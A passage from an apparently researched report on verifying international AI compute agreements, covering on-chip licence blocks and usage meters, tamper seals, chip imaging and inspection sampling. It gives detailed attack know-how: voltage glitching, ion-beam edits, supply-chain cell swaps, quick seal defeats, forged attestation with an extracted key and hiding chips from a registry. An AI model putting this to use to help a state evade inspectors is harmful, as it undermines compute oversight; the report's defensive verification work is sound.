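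Having many blocks may give little protection against glitches, because an attacker does not have to make them all fail in the same attempt. A block that has accepted a false licence keeps its allowance while the attacker works on the rest. Suppose a voltage dip makes any given block accept a false licence once in 780 attempts, the success rate on AMD's Zen 3 processor. About 7,600 attempts would then be enough for all 10,000 blocks, which at three seconds each takes a little over six hours. The attacker would have to repeat this whenever the allowance ran out, and would need a dip that does not crash the chip, since a restart sets every allowance back to zero. These numbers come from a very different circuit, but they suggest that the glitch detector matters more than the number of blocks.

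### From an off-switch to a usage meter

A usage allowance that is erased when the power goes off cannot show what a chip did last week. But an off-switch might make a record of past use unnecessary while the chip travels from site A to site B. The inspectors would watch the host state cut the power at site A and issue no licences until the chip reached site B. Without a licence, the chip could not do useful work on the road. The inspectors would have to be sure that the power was off, because a chip running on a battery could use whatever allowance it had left.

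Petrie also describes a block that does not need a random number generator. It has its own identity number and a row of antifuses, and blows one antifuse for each licence it uses. Petrie estimates that 2,000 antifuses would cover daily licences for five years. The number of blown antifuses is a coarse measure of usage, and it would also expose a stolen signing key. If the inspectors have issued 1,200 licences and 1,206 antifuses are blown, somebody else signed six of the licences.

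The weak point is the circuit that supplies the high voltage for blowing antifuses, which several blocks would probably share. Petrie notes that an attacker might disable this circuit. The counters would then stop. Each block combines its identity number with its count to make the number that the authority signs, so if the count does not rise, that number stays the same and the previous licence works again. The block should therefore confirm that the new antifuse has blown before it accepts a licence.

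As future work, Petrie suggests that each block could sign a record of the computations it has controlled, which would give the chip thousands of copies of a usage meter. An attacker has to disable most of the blocks to defeat the off-switch and run an unlicensed chip, but a host state would have to falsify every block to hide a metered chip's use, because a single untouched block would sign the true number. With 10,000 blocks on a chip, a few would presumably fail on their own, so the parties would have to agree on how many inconsistent readings to tolerate.

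Each block would then need its own private key. For 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, the inspectors' registry would hold 100 million public keys, which would fit on a laptop. Protecting the private keys is harder, since each block would have to sign without leaking its key through its power consumption.

### Are 40,000 transistors enough?

Ansari doubts that Petrie's transistor budget is large enough to protect the security blocks well, judging by how many transistors such protection takes in smartcards and payment terminals. A well-protected security circuit takes the same time whatever data it handles, mixes its data with random values so that power measurements reveal little, and contains glitch detectors. Ansari adds that the blocks are exposed all over the die, whereas a flexHEG designer can concentrate protection on one enclosure, although that enclosure becomes a single point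 of failure.

This objection to the off-switch is only partly convincing. Checking a signature involves no secret, so an attacker would learn nothing useful by measuring a block's power consumption. The objection to weak glitch protection still applies, and the six-hour calculation shows why it matters. Both parts of the objection apply in full to a meter whose blocks sign their own records.

A designer could use larger blocks. At 200,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up 2.5% of an H100's transistors, and 2,000 blocks would fit in the original 0.5%. It is hard to say whether that is enough without a working example. According to Ansari, nobody has manufactured Petrie's blocks or tested them against physical attack.

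### What it would cost to break 10,000 chips

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules would mostly change firmware or disguise their work. Well-funded non-state groups could also measure power consumption and glitch chips, but only selectively. States with failure-analysis laboratories could edit circuits with an ion beam, probe them, and reverse engineer the whole chip. Ansari argues that these laboratory attacks "do not scale", because altering thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a very capable state.

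This claim covers only laboratory attacks, but a state can also use cheaper methods, such as Kate's glitch boards, which cost about $10 each. Even for laboratory attacks, whether the claim holds depends on how many changes each chip needs.

If each FIB edit took an hour, one edit on each of 10,000 chips would take 10,000 machine hours, or about six weeks for ten machines running day and night. A state could easily manage that. A thousand edits on each chip would take 10 million machine hours, which would keep more than 1,100 machines running for a year.

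Machine time is only part of the cost. Suppose the machine and its operator cost $400 an hour, as at the university laboratory mentioned earlier. A technician, at $100 an hour, spends 20 hours removing, thinning, refitting and testing each chip. This preparation breaks one chip in ten, and one edit in 1,000 destroys the chip. A replacement chip costs $20,000. Developing the method takes 50 specialists five years, at $200,000 a year each. All of these figures are guesses except the machine rate and the price of the chip.

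The last column of the table covers a different attack. All the chips share one secret, and the state dismantles ten of them to read it, using ten machine hours per chip.

| Cost to the state | One edit per chip | 1,000 edits per chip | One secret shared by all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine time | $4 million | $6.9 billion | $40,000 |
| Preparation | $22 million | $60 million | $20,000 |
| Ruined chips | $22 million | $400 million | $200,000 |
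| Development | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Total for 10,000 chips | $98 million | $7.4 billion | $50 million |
| The next 10,000 chips | $48 million | $7.4 billion | Nothing |

With one edit per chip, the state pays about $9,800 for each accelerator it can use in secret, roughly half the price of an A100. That is not economically implausible, and it is well within the budget of Petrie's billion-dollar project, if the project had the skills. With 1,000 edits, the cost rises to about $740,000 per chip, which is economically implausible, as Ansari claims.

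Ruined chips are a bigger obstacle for the attacker than the table suggests. If one edit in 1,000 destroys the chip, 37% of chips survive 1,000 edits, but if one in 100 does, only about one chip in 23,000 survives. It is uncertain whether anyone can reliably make even one such edit on a 5 nm accelerator, so assuming a failure rate of one in 1,000 is generous to the attacker. An attacker who needed only one edit per chip would avoid this problem, so a meter with one counter and one signing circuit is a poor design even if both are very well protected.

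Preparing enough chips for the one-edit attack would also keep about 110 technicians busy for a year, and any of them might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats information from such staff as a means of verification in its own right. It recommends programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, and interviews in which staff would have to lie convincingly to hide the project. It also warns that AI could reduce the number of people such projects need.

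A shared secret removes most of this cost. In Petrie's design, that secret is the private key that signs licences, and no chip contains it. Someone who stole it could license every chip that accepts its signatures. Petrie suggests dividing control of the key among several parties who must cooperate to sign, keeping it in hardware security modules like those banks use, and using a different key for each batch of chips.

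A flaw in the block design would have the same effect, since every block on every chip would share it. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several kinds of block on one die, including some that use no cryptography. Such a block would contain 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows, and each licence would have to include 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. Guessing them would take about a year if the block allows one guess a second.

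### Tampering before the chip leaves the factory

Ansari thinks states pose a more serious danger through the supply chain than through laboratory attacks. A hidden change inserted during design, manufacturing or packaging ends up in every chip of the production run. For example, the change might stop the meter when a certain pattern of data arrives. The host state could then use all 10,000 chips unmetered without opening any of them, so there would be no scratches or altered solder joints as evidence.

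The host state could do this if its own companies designed or made the chips. If a rival's companies did, it would instead worry that the meter contained a hidden means of spying on its work or disabling its chips. Both sides would therefore want to check the silicon.

An expert on chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues in an interview that many employees would normally learn of a change to the masks, the templates that print a chip's layers. The software requires approvals, several people sign off on each change, and tests are run to detect anomalies. A state with power over the company could order these employees to keep quiet, but more people would have to stay silent than if a small laboratory team carried out an attack.

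Inspectors can also check finished chips. Baker and colleagues describe grinding a sample down layer by layer, photographing each layer with an electron microscope, and comparing the pictures with the agreed layout. The inspectors must also confirm that the layout does what the designers say it does. They could save time by grinding several copies to different depths at once and examining only the security circuits. A change to a whole production run is in every chip, so a thorough examination of a small sample is enough. If the chips used Petrie's blocks, the inspectors would also have to check that no route through the chip avoids the blocks.

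Some changes would probably escape the microscope. Cankaya points to researchers who sabotaged a circuit without adding gates or changing its layout. They altered only the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, and Cankaya calls the result nearly impossible to detect. If somebody weakened the random number generators in Petrie's blocks this way, the numbers might start to repeat, and old licences would work again. Petrie's blocks with antifuse counters would not have this weakness, which is another reason to mix designs.

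Correcting a silicon fault that inspectors found after the chips had gone into service would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They see an inherent conflict in having the same chip do the work and verify it, since every security improvement may delay the chip's release or reduce its performance. Separate monitoring devices avoid this conflict, and inspectors can add them to existing accelerators.

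### A system that does not trust the chip

Cankaya goes further and recommends that researchers give low priority to building accelerators or general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust, and according to Cankaya, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Confidential computing does not solve the problem, because each side would have to believe the other's companies could resist their own government.

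Cankaya gives a similar reason for not relying on seals, signing keys or PUFs alone. Nobody can be sure that a seal or a PUF will stop a rival state, because nobody knows everything the state can do. The state can also buy the same equipment and rehearse its attack in secret until it works. These measures remain in the system as extra layers, so an attacker would have to get through all of them at once, on every attempt. Guards, cameras and sensors would watch who enters the building and which devices they touch.

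Cankaya also wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, on hardware they already own, for less than 10% of the hardware's cost and ideally less than 1%. A new chip with a better meter would take years.

The system mainly checks what working data centres do. Devices on the network cables hash all the data that enters or leaves a group of servers. Only the hashes go to the inspectors, and the owner keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner must bring the matching data to a sealed room inside the data centre. Computers supplied by the owner, the inspectors and a third party repeat the calculations there and compare the results. If the results match what the owner declared, the inspectors learn nothing else about the owner's work.

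Each side needs to trust only its own computers and some simple optical parts that both sides must trust. One such part is a splitter, which copies a light signal through fused glass fibres and contains no electronics, so an inspector can check it under a microscope. A cheat would have to make the inspectors' devices produce hashes that matched a false but plausible account of the work, because switching the devices off would leave hashes missing and alert the inspectors.

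Cankaya's system does not have to catch every violation. Like the covertly adversarial state that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the cheat wants to remain undetected, and cheating stops being worthwhile when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain from cheating, a detection chance of just over 10% would be enough to deter it. This assumes that a state caught cheating would be blamed, but Cankaya acknowledges that a mismatch could also come from a software error or a cosmic ray. In the comments on the forum version, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, one reader argued that a cheat could hide among the false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore the alarms. Cankaya leaves open how to settle such cases.

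An idle stockpile would raise fewer of these difficulties. Chips that nobody may use produce no traffic to check, so guards and an electricity meter would be most of what site A and site B need.

### Chips that leave the guarded site

Cankaya assumes that the hardware is guarded while in use, and adds that a complete design would also have to secure every other stage of its life. The working paper does not explain how to secure one of those stages, transport. A lorry has no cameras or monitored cables. If the host state stopped on the way and ran the chips on its own power supply, the inspectors would receive no hashes from them, and the chips would carry no count to compare at site B. The inspectors could overwrite the chips' memory on arrival, which would stop the state from bringing data into the site but would not reveal what it had done on the road.

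Running 10,000 chips for six days would give 1.44 million chip-hours, about 7% of what Meta's 16,000 H100s could supply during the 54 days of Llama 3 training mentioned earlier. The state would get less than this because it would have to unpack the chips in a hidden building, connect and cool them, supply perhaps 12 megawatts, and pack them up again in time. Many small shipments would be easier to exploit, as would chips that never arrived.

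However, the system has an advantage over a meter once the chips reach site B. A host state that extracted a chip's attestation key during one unguarded journey could forge that chip's reports for years. Under Cankaya's system, the state would gain little by altering an accelerator in transit, because the inspectors at site B never rely on the accelerator's own reports.

The simplest way to close the gap is to send inspectors with the shipment. Moving 10,000 accelerators in 139 racks, ten racks to a lorry, would take 14 lorries. Four inspectors per lorry for six days, at $1,000 a day each, would cost about $336,000, or $34 per accelerator, which is far less than any enclosure would cost. Rival states have accepted similar arrangements before. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on Cankaya's proposal, recounts how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory,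 X-raying every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

Baker and colleagues propose a less intrusive check. Inspectors would verify the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction, using cameras and hard-to-copy identifiers. This would reveal missing chips, but probably not a few days of secret use of chips that arrived on time.

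The host state might refuse an escort if the route or destination was a military secret. Petrie's off-switch would suit such a journey, because the inspectors could withhold licences until the chips arrived. But no accelerator on the market has such a switch, so for now the inspectors would have to rely on sealed crates and a careful examination at both ends.

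## What an inspector could find on a tampered chip

Nuclear inspectors have checked for signs of tampering for decades, often by examining seals. A seal closes a wire loop around a lid or hatch so that an inspector can later tell whether somebody opened the loop, though it doesn't keep anyone out. The IAEA verified 27,900 seals on nuclear material and on its own equipment in 2021. Crates of accelerators shipped between sites would probably carry similar seals.

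### Seals on nuclear material

The IAEA's traditional seal, which dates from the 1960s, is a wire whose two ends meet inside a small copper and brass cap that snaps shut. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada et al., 2024) explains that staff scratch a random pattern into each cap by hand before it goes into the field. On the next visit the inspector checks the wire, cuts it, and takes the cap back to Vienna, where colleagues compare the scratches with the record. A forger could make an identical cap, but would also have to reproduce the scratches inside it.

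In 2022 the IAEA presented a successor made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with patterns etched into its parts, which an inspector can check on the spot with a handheld reader. Inspectors also leave cameras and other instruments behind, some with optical fibres running through the walls of the housing so that a drill would break them. Other designs use glass or ceramic because the fragments are hard to put back together.

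White and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States advise replacing seals regularly. The longer a seal stays in place, the longer an adversary has to plan an attack on it. Keeping the same seal design in use also gives an adversary more time, and the IAEA has used the metal cap seal for more than 45 years.

*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) reports that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory defeated all 94 seal designs it tested. A defeat meant getting at the protected object without leaving any evidence that the seal's own inspection procedure would detect. The 132 attacks took 4.3 minutes on average, ranging from three seconds to a little over two hours, with about $56 of tools and supplies. Expensive seals were hardly better, since each extra dollar in a seal's price added less than a second to the time needed.

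By 2006 the team had studied 244 seal designs in detail. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) reports that the fastest attack on each took a practised person 1.4 minutes on average, with a median of 43 seconds. Seals used in nuclear applications did no better. About 19% of the designs play a role in nuclear safeguards, according to the slides *cargo security issues 2006* (2006). At 1.4 minutes a seal, one person could open and reseal the 139 racks in the earlier example in a little over three hours.

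These results are weaker evidence against the IAEA than they appear. The team published totals, not results for named seals, so they don't show how the metal cap fares when experts in Vienna examine it. The tests also predate the new seal. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) argues that defeating a seal mainly means fooling people, so training matters more than hardware. Johnston and colleagues found simple, cheap countermeasures to 60% of the attacks, often a change in how somebody installs or checks the seal. To use them, an inspector has to know the likely attacks and practise on samples of attacked seals.

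Johnston and colleagues also see a flaw in ordinary seals, which have to preserve the evidence of tampering until the inspector comes and so give the intruder time to remove it. They built seals that hold a secret from the start and erase it when somebody opens the container. The intruder then has no evidence to remove and would have to restore a secret they don't know. One of these seals, the Time Trap, uses $8 of parts. It sits inside the container and calculates a new two-letter code every minute. When light comes in, it erases its key and displays the time and the code for that minute. An intruder leaving a counterfeit would have to guess the code for the minute when the inspector opens the container, with a one in 169 chance of being right. IBM's enclosures and PUF covers follow the same principle.

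### Marks on the board

Inspectors examining the accelerators would look for different signs of tampering depending on the attack. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which inspectors searched for such signs on real accelerators, so the table is based on what each attack requires.

| Attack | What it may leave | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | Solder marks or changed parts, or nothing if the chip sits in a socket | Photographs of the board, electrical comparison |
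| Recording of power use | Solder marks at most | Photographs of the board |
| Memory interposer | Nothing certain after removal | The server, while the device is still in place |
| Laser | Polished or thinned silicon | The back of the die |
| Microprobing or ion-beam edit | Holes, deposited metal, signs of repackaging | The die and the package, down to the wiring |
| Reading fuses by dismantling the chip | No working chip | The registry |

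Photographs are the cheapest method. Each solder joint has its own irregular shape, like the scratches in the IAEA's cap, and a technician who removes a wire and remelts the joint will find it hard to restore the shape in the inspectors' photograph from site A. Photographs would work against Kate's attack on the GA100, but not against the attack on AMD's socketed processors, where the solder marks are on another board.

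Electrical measurements can reveal changes that a photograph misses. A chip draws its power through a chain of regulator, capacitors, copper tracks and package wiring. The chain's impedance, its resistance to alternating current, varies with frequency, and each part affects it in a different frequency range. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) uses this measurement to detect counterfeit chips, and it can also expose changes to a board. If an attacker removed a capacitor to make a voltage dip sharper, the impedance would change. If the attacker then soldered on a new capacitor of the same type, the remaining difference might be too small to tell from ordinary variation.

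*ChipletQuake* (2025) describes a way to measure the shared power network from inside a package that holds several dies, such as an H100, which has memory stacks beside the GPU. The aim is to detect a swapped die, or probes on the wiring between dies, even when the alteration is inactive. But a host state that can tamper with a meter might also tamper with a sensor on the same die, so inspectors would do better to bring their own instrument and measure from outside.

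The interposers used in TEE.fail and DDRop plug into memory sockets. Removing them leaves at most a few scratches on the contacts, which replacing a faulty memory module would also leave. Inspectors would therefore have to find the device while it is in use. DDRop's board takes minutes to install and presumably no longer to remove, so even an unannounced inspection would fail if guards could delay the inspectors at the gate for 15 minutes.

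### Looking through the silicon

To attack an accelerator with a laser, an attacker first removes the cooler, which covers the back of the die. A missing cooler or fresh thermal paste is weak evidence of tampering, since technicians also remove coolers for ordinary maintenance. Thinned silicon is much stronger evidence, because inspectors can measure the die's thickness, and an attacker who has ground it from several tenths of a millimetre down to a few thousandths cannot put the material back.

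The attacker could glue a new slab of silicon on top of the chip, but acoustic microscopy might expose the joint. Chipmakers use this method to find faults in packages. An instrument sends ultrasound into the chip and records the echoes, which are strong wherever there is a thin layer of air. The method might also reveal a package that somebody has opened and closed again. There seems to be no published test of it on a reopened accelerator, so its success rate is unknown.

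Infrared light passes through silicon, so it can show what lies under the back of the die. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023), the hardware designer Andrew Huang lit chips with infrared LEDs and photographed them, without damage and still on their circuit boards, using ordinary digital cameras with the infrared filters removed. Each exposure takes several seconds. A commercial tool that does something similar with a scanning laser costs roughly a million dollars.

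The pictures resolve details of one to two micrometres, enough to count memory blocks and outline the main parts of the chip. An inspector could not see a single severed wire in them, since even a logic gate on a 28 nm chip is only about 0.8 micrometres tall, and those on an accelerator are smaller. But an attacker using an ion beam from the back of the chip first has to dig away the silicon above the wire, and the inspector might well see that pit, which is far wider than the wire.

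Huang warns that when a chip's design is secret, someone examining an image of it doesn't know what should be there. This is less of a problem for treaty inspectors, who could photograph each die at site A and look for differences at site B without understanding the circuit.

X-ray tomography reaches deeper into the chip, using a computer to build a three-dimensional picture from images taken at many angles. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial machines resolve details of 300 nanometres to one micrometre. That should be enough to show broken connections in the package and perhaps damage to the wide wires in the upper layers. Physicists have reached 4 nanometres with synchrotrons, which are building-sized particle accelerators. Few exist, and Huang points out that the chip has to travel there and back, which gives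 a courier the chance to interfere with it.

Fonseca and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, built a laboratory machine that comes closer to the synchrotron. It resolved details of 75 to 80 nanometres on a 130 nm chip, but they first had to thin the sample to about 12 micrometres, which destroyed the chip. Scanning an area of roughly 25 by 10 micrometres took just over ten hours, though they think two hours would have been enough. At two hours per patch, one machine would need about 750 years to scan a whole GA100 die. A signing circuit 100 micrometres square would take 80 hours, which is feasible if the inspectors know where the circuit is.

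### Comparing a chip with its design

The most thorough examination is the one that Baker and colleagues describe, with an electron microscope and a dismantled chip. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested how reliably this exposes alterations. They had four chips of their own design, made by processes from 90 to 28 nm. Since they could not alter finished chips, one group secretly changed the design files instead, making ten changes per chip. The other group removed the silicon from the back, photographed the lowest layer, and had software compare each standard cell with the file. (A standard cell is a ready-made block of a few transistors that performs one logical function.)

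| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. The 517 false alarms are few among 3.4 million cells, but someone has to check each one by eye. Debris or dust caused 161 of them. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), a single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip, and a clean room and a microscope built for chips should give better results.

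Some changes would escape an inspector even with better images. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images by comparing the positions of the vias, the small metal plugs that connect a cell to the wiring, and found every planted change. The researchers also searched for pairs of cells that do different things but have identical via patterns. They found one pair at 90 nm, none at 65 nm, one at 40 nm and five at 28 nm. The two cells in a pair usually give opposite outputs. In a 28 nm processor design, swapping two such cells gave every program full privileges. The researchers never manufactured this processor, but the images of the cells would have looked the same.

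Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to grow as processes shrink, so it would be worse in 7 and 5 nm accelerators, although the only evidence below 40 nm comes from one set of 28 nm cells. Designers can address it at the design stage by leaving out the confusable cell types. Leaving out all nine in the 28 nm design added only 0.013% to its area and 0.047% to its delays. A treaty could require designers to leave such cells out of the meter and the signing circuit.

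Swapping cells requires altering the design or the masks, so only a state that controls the factory could do it. Editing finished chips with an ion beam leaves cruder marks, but an edit to the upper wiring would not appear in photographs of the lowest layer, so inspectors would have to image the wiring as well.

The chips in the study were also tiny. Puschner and colleagues photographed just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip in 36 hours. At that rate a GA100 would take three and a half years, and its finer structures would need more detailed images, which take longer. The time also depends on the imaging settings. *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (University of Florida, 2021) gives times from minutes to almost 31 days for the same small 130 nm chip. With pixels one nanometre wide and two microseconds for each, one square millimetre takes 23 days, and one layer of a GA100 takes 52 years.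 Inspectors would have to image only the security circuits, as Baker and colleagues suggest, and would not see anything the state had altered elsewhere.

### How many chips to examine

Inspectors can use destructive examination only on a sample of chips. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends combining it with cut-and-choose, in which inspectors destroy chips picked at random and the others go into use. Destroying 300 chips at $20,000 each would cost $6 million. Inspectors could take photographs and infrared images of the same number for little more than the cost of labour.

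Suppose a stock contains N chips, the host state has tampered with k of them, and the inspectors examine n at random. If they recognise a tampered chip with probability d, each chip they draw has a chance of d × k/N of exposing the state. The chance that at least one of them does so is approximately

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − d × k/N)ⁿ

If 100 of 10,000 chips have been tampered with and the inspection never misses, each randomly chosen chip has a 1% chance of revealing tampering. Inspecting 300 chips gives a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one tampered chip. If the inspection misses half of the tampered chips, the chance falls to 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%, and the inspectors would need to examine about 600 chips to reach 95%.

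A hundred chips are of little use for training a large model. If the state had altered all 10,000, inspectors who missed 99 out of 100 tampered chips would still have a 95% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300. A state that needs many chips therefore has to hide its tampering extremely well, and even a mediocre inspection is worth carrying out.

But the formula assumes that misses are independent. A state that rehearses on spare chips may find a way to hide its marks from a particular method every time. If the inspectors think there is an even chance that it has done so, their chance of detecting tampering on 100 chips in the stock by sampling 300 falls from 95% to about 48%. Examining the entire stock would not raise it above 50%. A second method that looks for a different kind of mark would help them far more than a larger sample. For attacks that leave no marks, d is zero,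 so inspectors cannot detect them with a sample of any size.

Inspectors should take two or three accelerators from each of the 139 racks, rather than open four racks and examine all 288 accelerators in them. If the state had put its 100 tampered chips in two racks, the chance that at least one of those racks was among the four would be under 6%. The inspectors should also wait until the shipment has arrived before drawing the numbers that select the sample, so that the state cannot sort the chips beforehand.

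### Innocent marks and secret designs

Repairs also leave marks. At the rate Meta reported when it trained Llama 3, up to 15% of a working stock would have a hardware fault in a year. If 15% did and technicians repaired all of those boards, a sample of 300 would contain about 45 with fresh solder. In the example with 100 tampered chips, the sample would contain only three of them. Inspectors who treated every mark as a violation would be wrong about 15 times as often as they were right. But if they ignored such marks, a state could disguise its own soldering as repair work.

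Inspectors could send the suspicious boards for closer examination, which would cost nearly $1 million if it destroyed 48 accelerators. Keeping records of repairs is cheaper. The state would announce each repair, hand over the old parts, and let inspectors take a new photograph for later comparison. This is easier with an idle stockpile because chips that have never been switched on shouldn't need repairs.

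Seals also raise false alarms. White and colleagues developed Puck, a transparent disc filled with coloured beads that turn black when air gets in. Of 83 discs, one darkened before use and four more when the researchers threaded the wire through. An inspector would notice most of these failures within a couple of hours and take another disc. Slow ageing was a bigger problem. After three or four months at room temperature, some discs had darkened enough for an inspector to mistake them for evidence of a break-in, and at 55 °C darkening began within days. The soft plugs around the wire caused this darkening, and the researchers had not managed to improve them. Such a seal might suit the journey better than years of storage, because six days in a cool lorry would hardly affect it.

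Secrecy limits what inspectors may photograph, because pictures sharp enough to expose an altered gate also reveal the manufacturer's design, and the inspectors may come from a rival country. The design files are easier to protect. Puschner and colleagues released only reduced files, and Dorschel and colleagues could still find every planted change with them. A manufacturer could therefore supply only a map showing the position and type of every cell.

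The pictures would have to stay in a laboratory that both sides watch, where software reports only the mismatches. Even then, one side may be unable to check the result. If American inspectors accused another state of altering Nvidia chips, they could have the full design from Nvidia, while the accused state would have to trust their account of what the circuit should look like. The parties would probably want to agree on reference pictures of untouched chips before any dispute arose.

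### Chips that never reach the inspector

All these calculations assume that the host state hands over the chips the inspectors choose. The state could open an accelerator, extract the attestation key with a probe, and get the chip working again. The chip could then train models in secret while a laptop uses the key to answer the inspectors' requests with a false reading of 9,314 hours. The drill holes would reveal the tampering, but if the inspectors ask for this chip, the state can say that it broke down last week and went to a recycler. Only the registry could show that something was wrong.

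Genuine failures do not depend on which chips the inspectors choose. If 1% of the stock breaks each year, the chance that at least one chip in a sample of 300 failed during the past week is about 6%. If the state had tampered with 100 of its 10,000 chips, it would on average have to explain why three of the sampled chips were missing. The chance of three genuine failures in that week is about one in 30,000. The parties could simplify this by agreeing that any chip reported missing after the draw counts as tampered with.

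A patient state would report the 100 chips as broken beforehand, a few each month. It would not need their keys, because scrapped chips don't have to submit reports. If 100 chips normally fail each year, another 100 would stand out, but inspectors may not know the normal failure rate, especially for a new model. They should therefore examine each broken chip, including its serial number and die, before removing it from the registry. Zonenberg and colleagues' method for reading antifuses leaves a polished die without its package, which would be hard to pass off as an ordinary failure, so a state that used it would more likely report the chip as lost or stolen.

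Chips could also be missing from the registry from the start. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to trace the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips using public sources and its own research. Epoch AI could assign 15.7 million to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China as a whole and the rest to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Governments can demand declarations that a research group cannot, so a treaty registry would begin with better data. But a state could leave chips off its declaration, and inspectors who sample from the registry would never draw them.

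Scher and Thiergart describe chips that prove their location by answering signed requests from servers around the world, fast enough that they must be nearby. A state with a chip's key could answer from somewhere the chip is not, so they also discuss a low-tech alternative in which inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras.

Undeclared chips still need a building and electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A state with a few thousand unregistered accelerators could spread them over several ordinary buildings and would not need to falsify a meter or defeat a seal.
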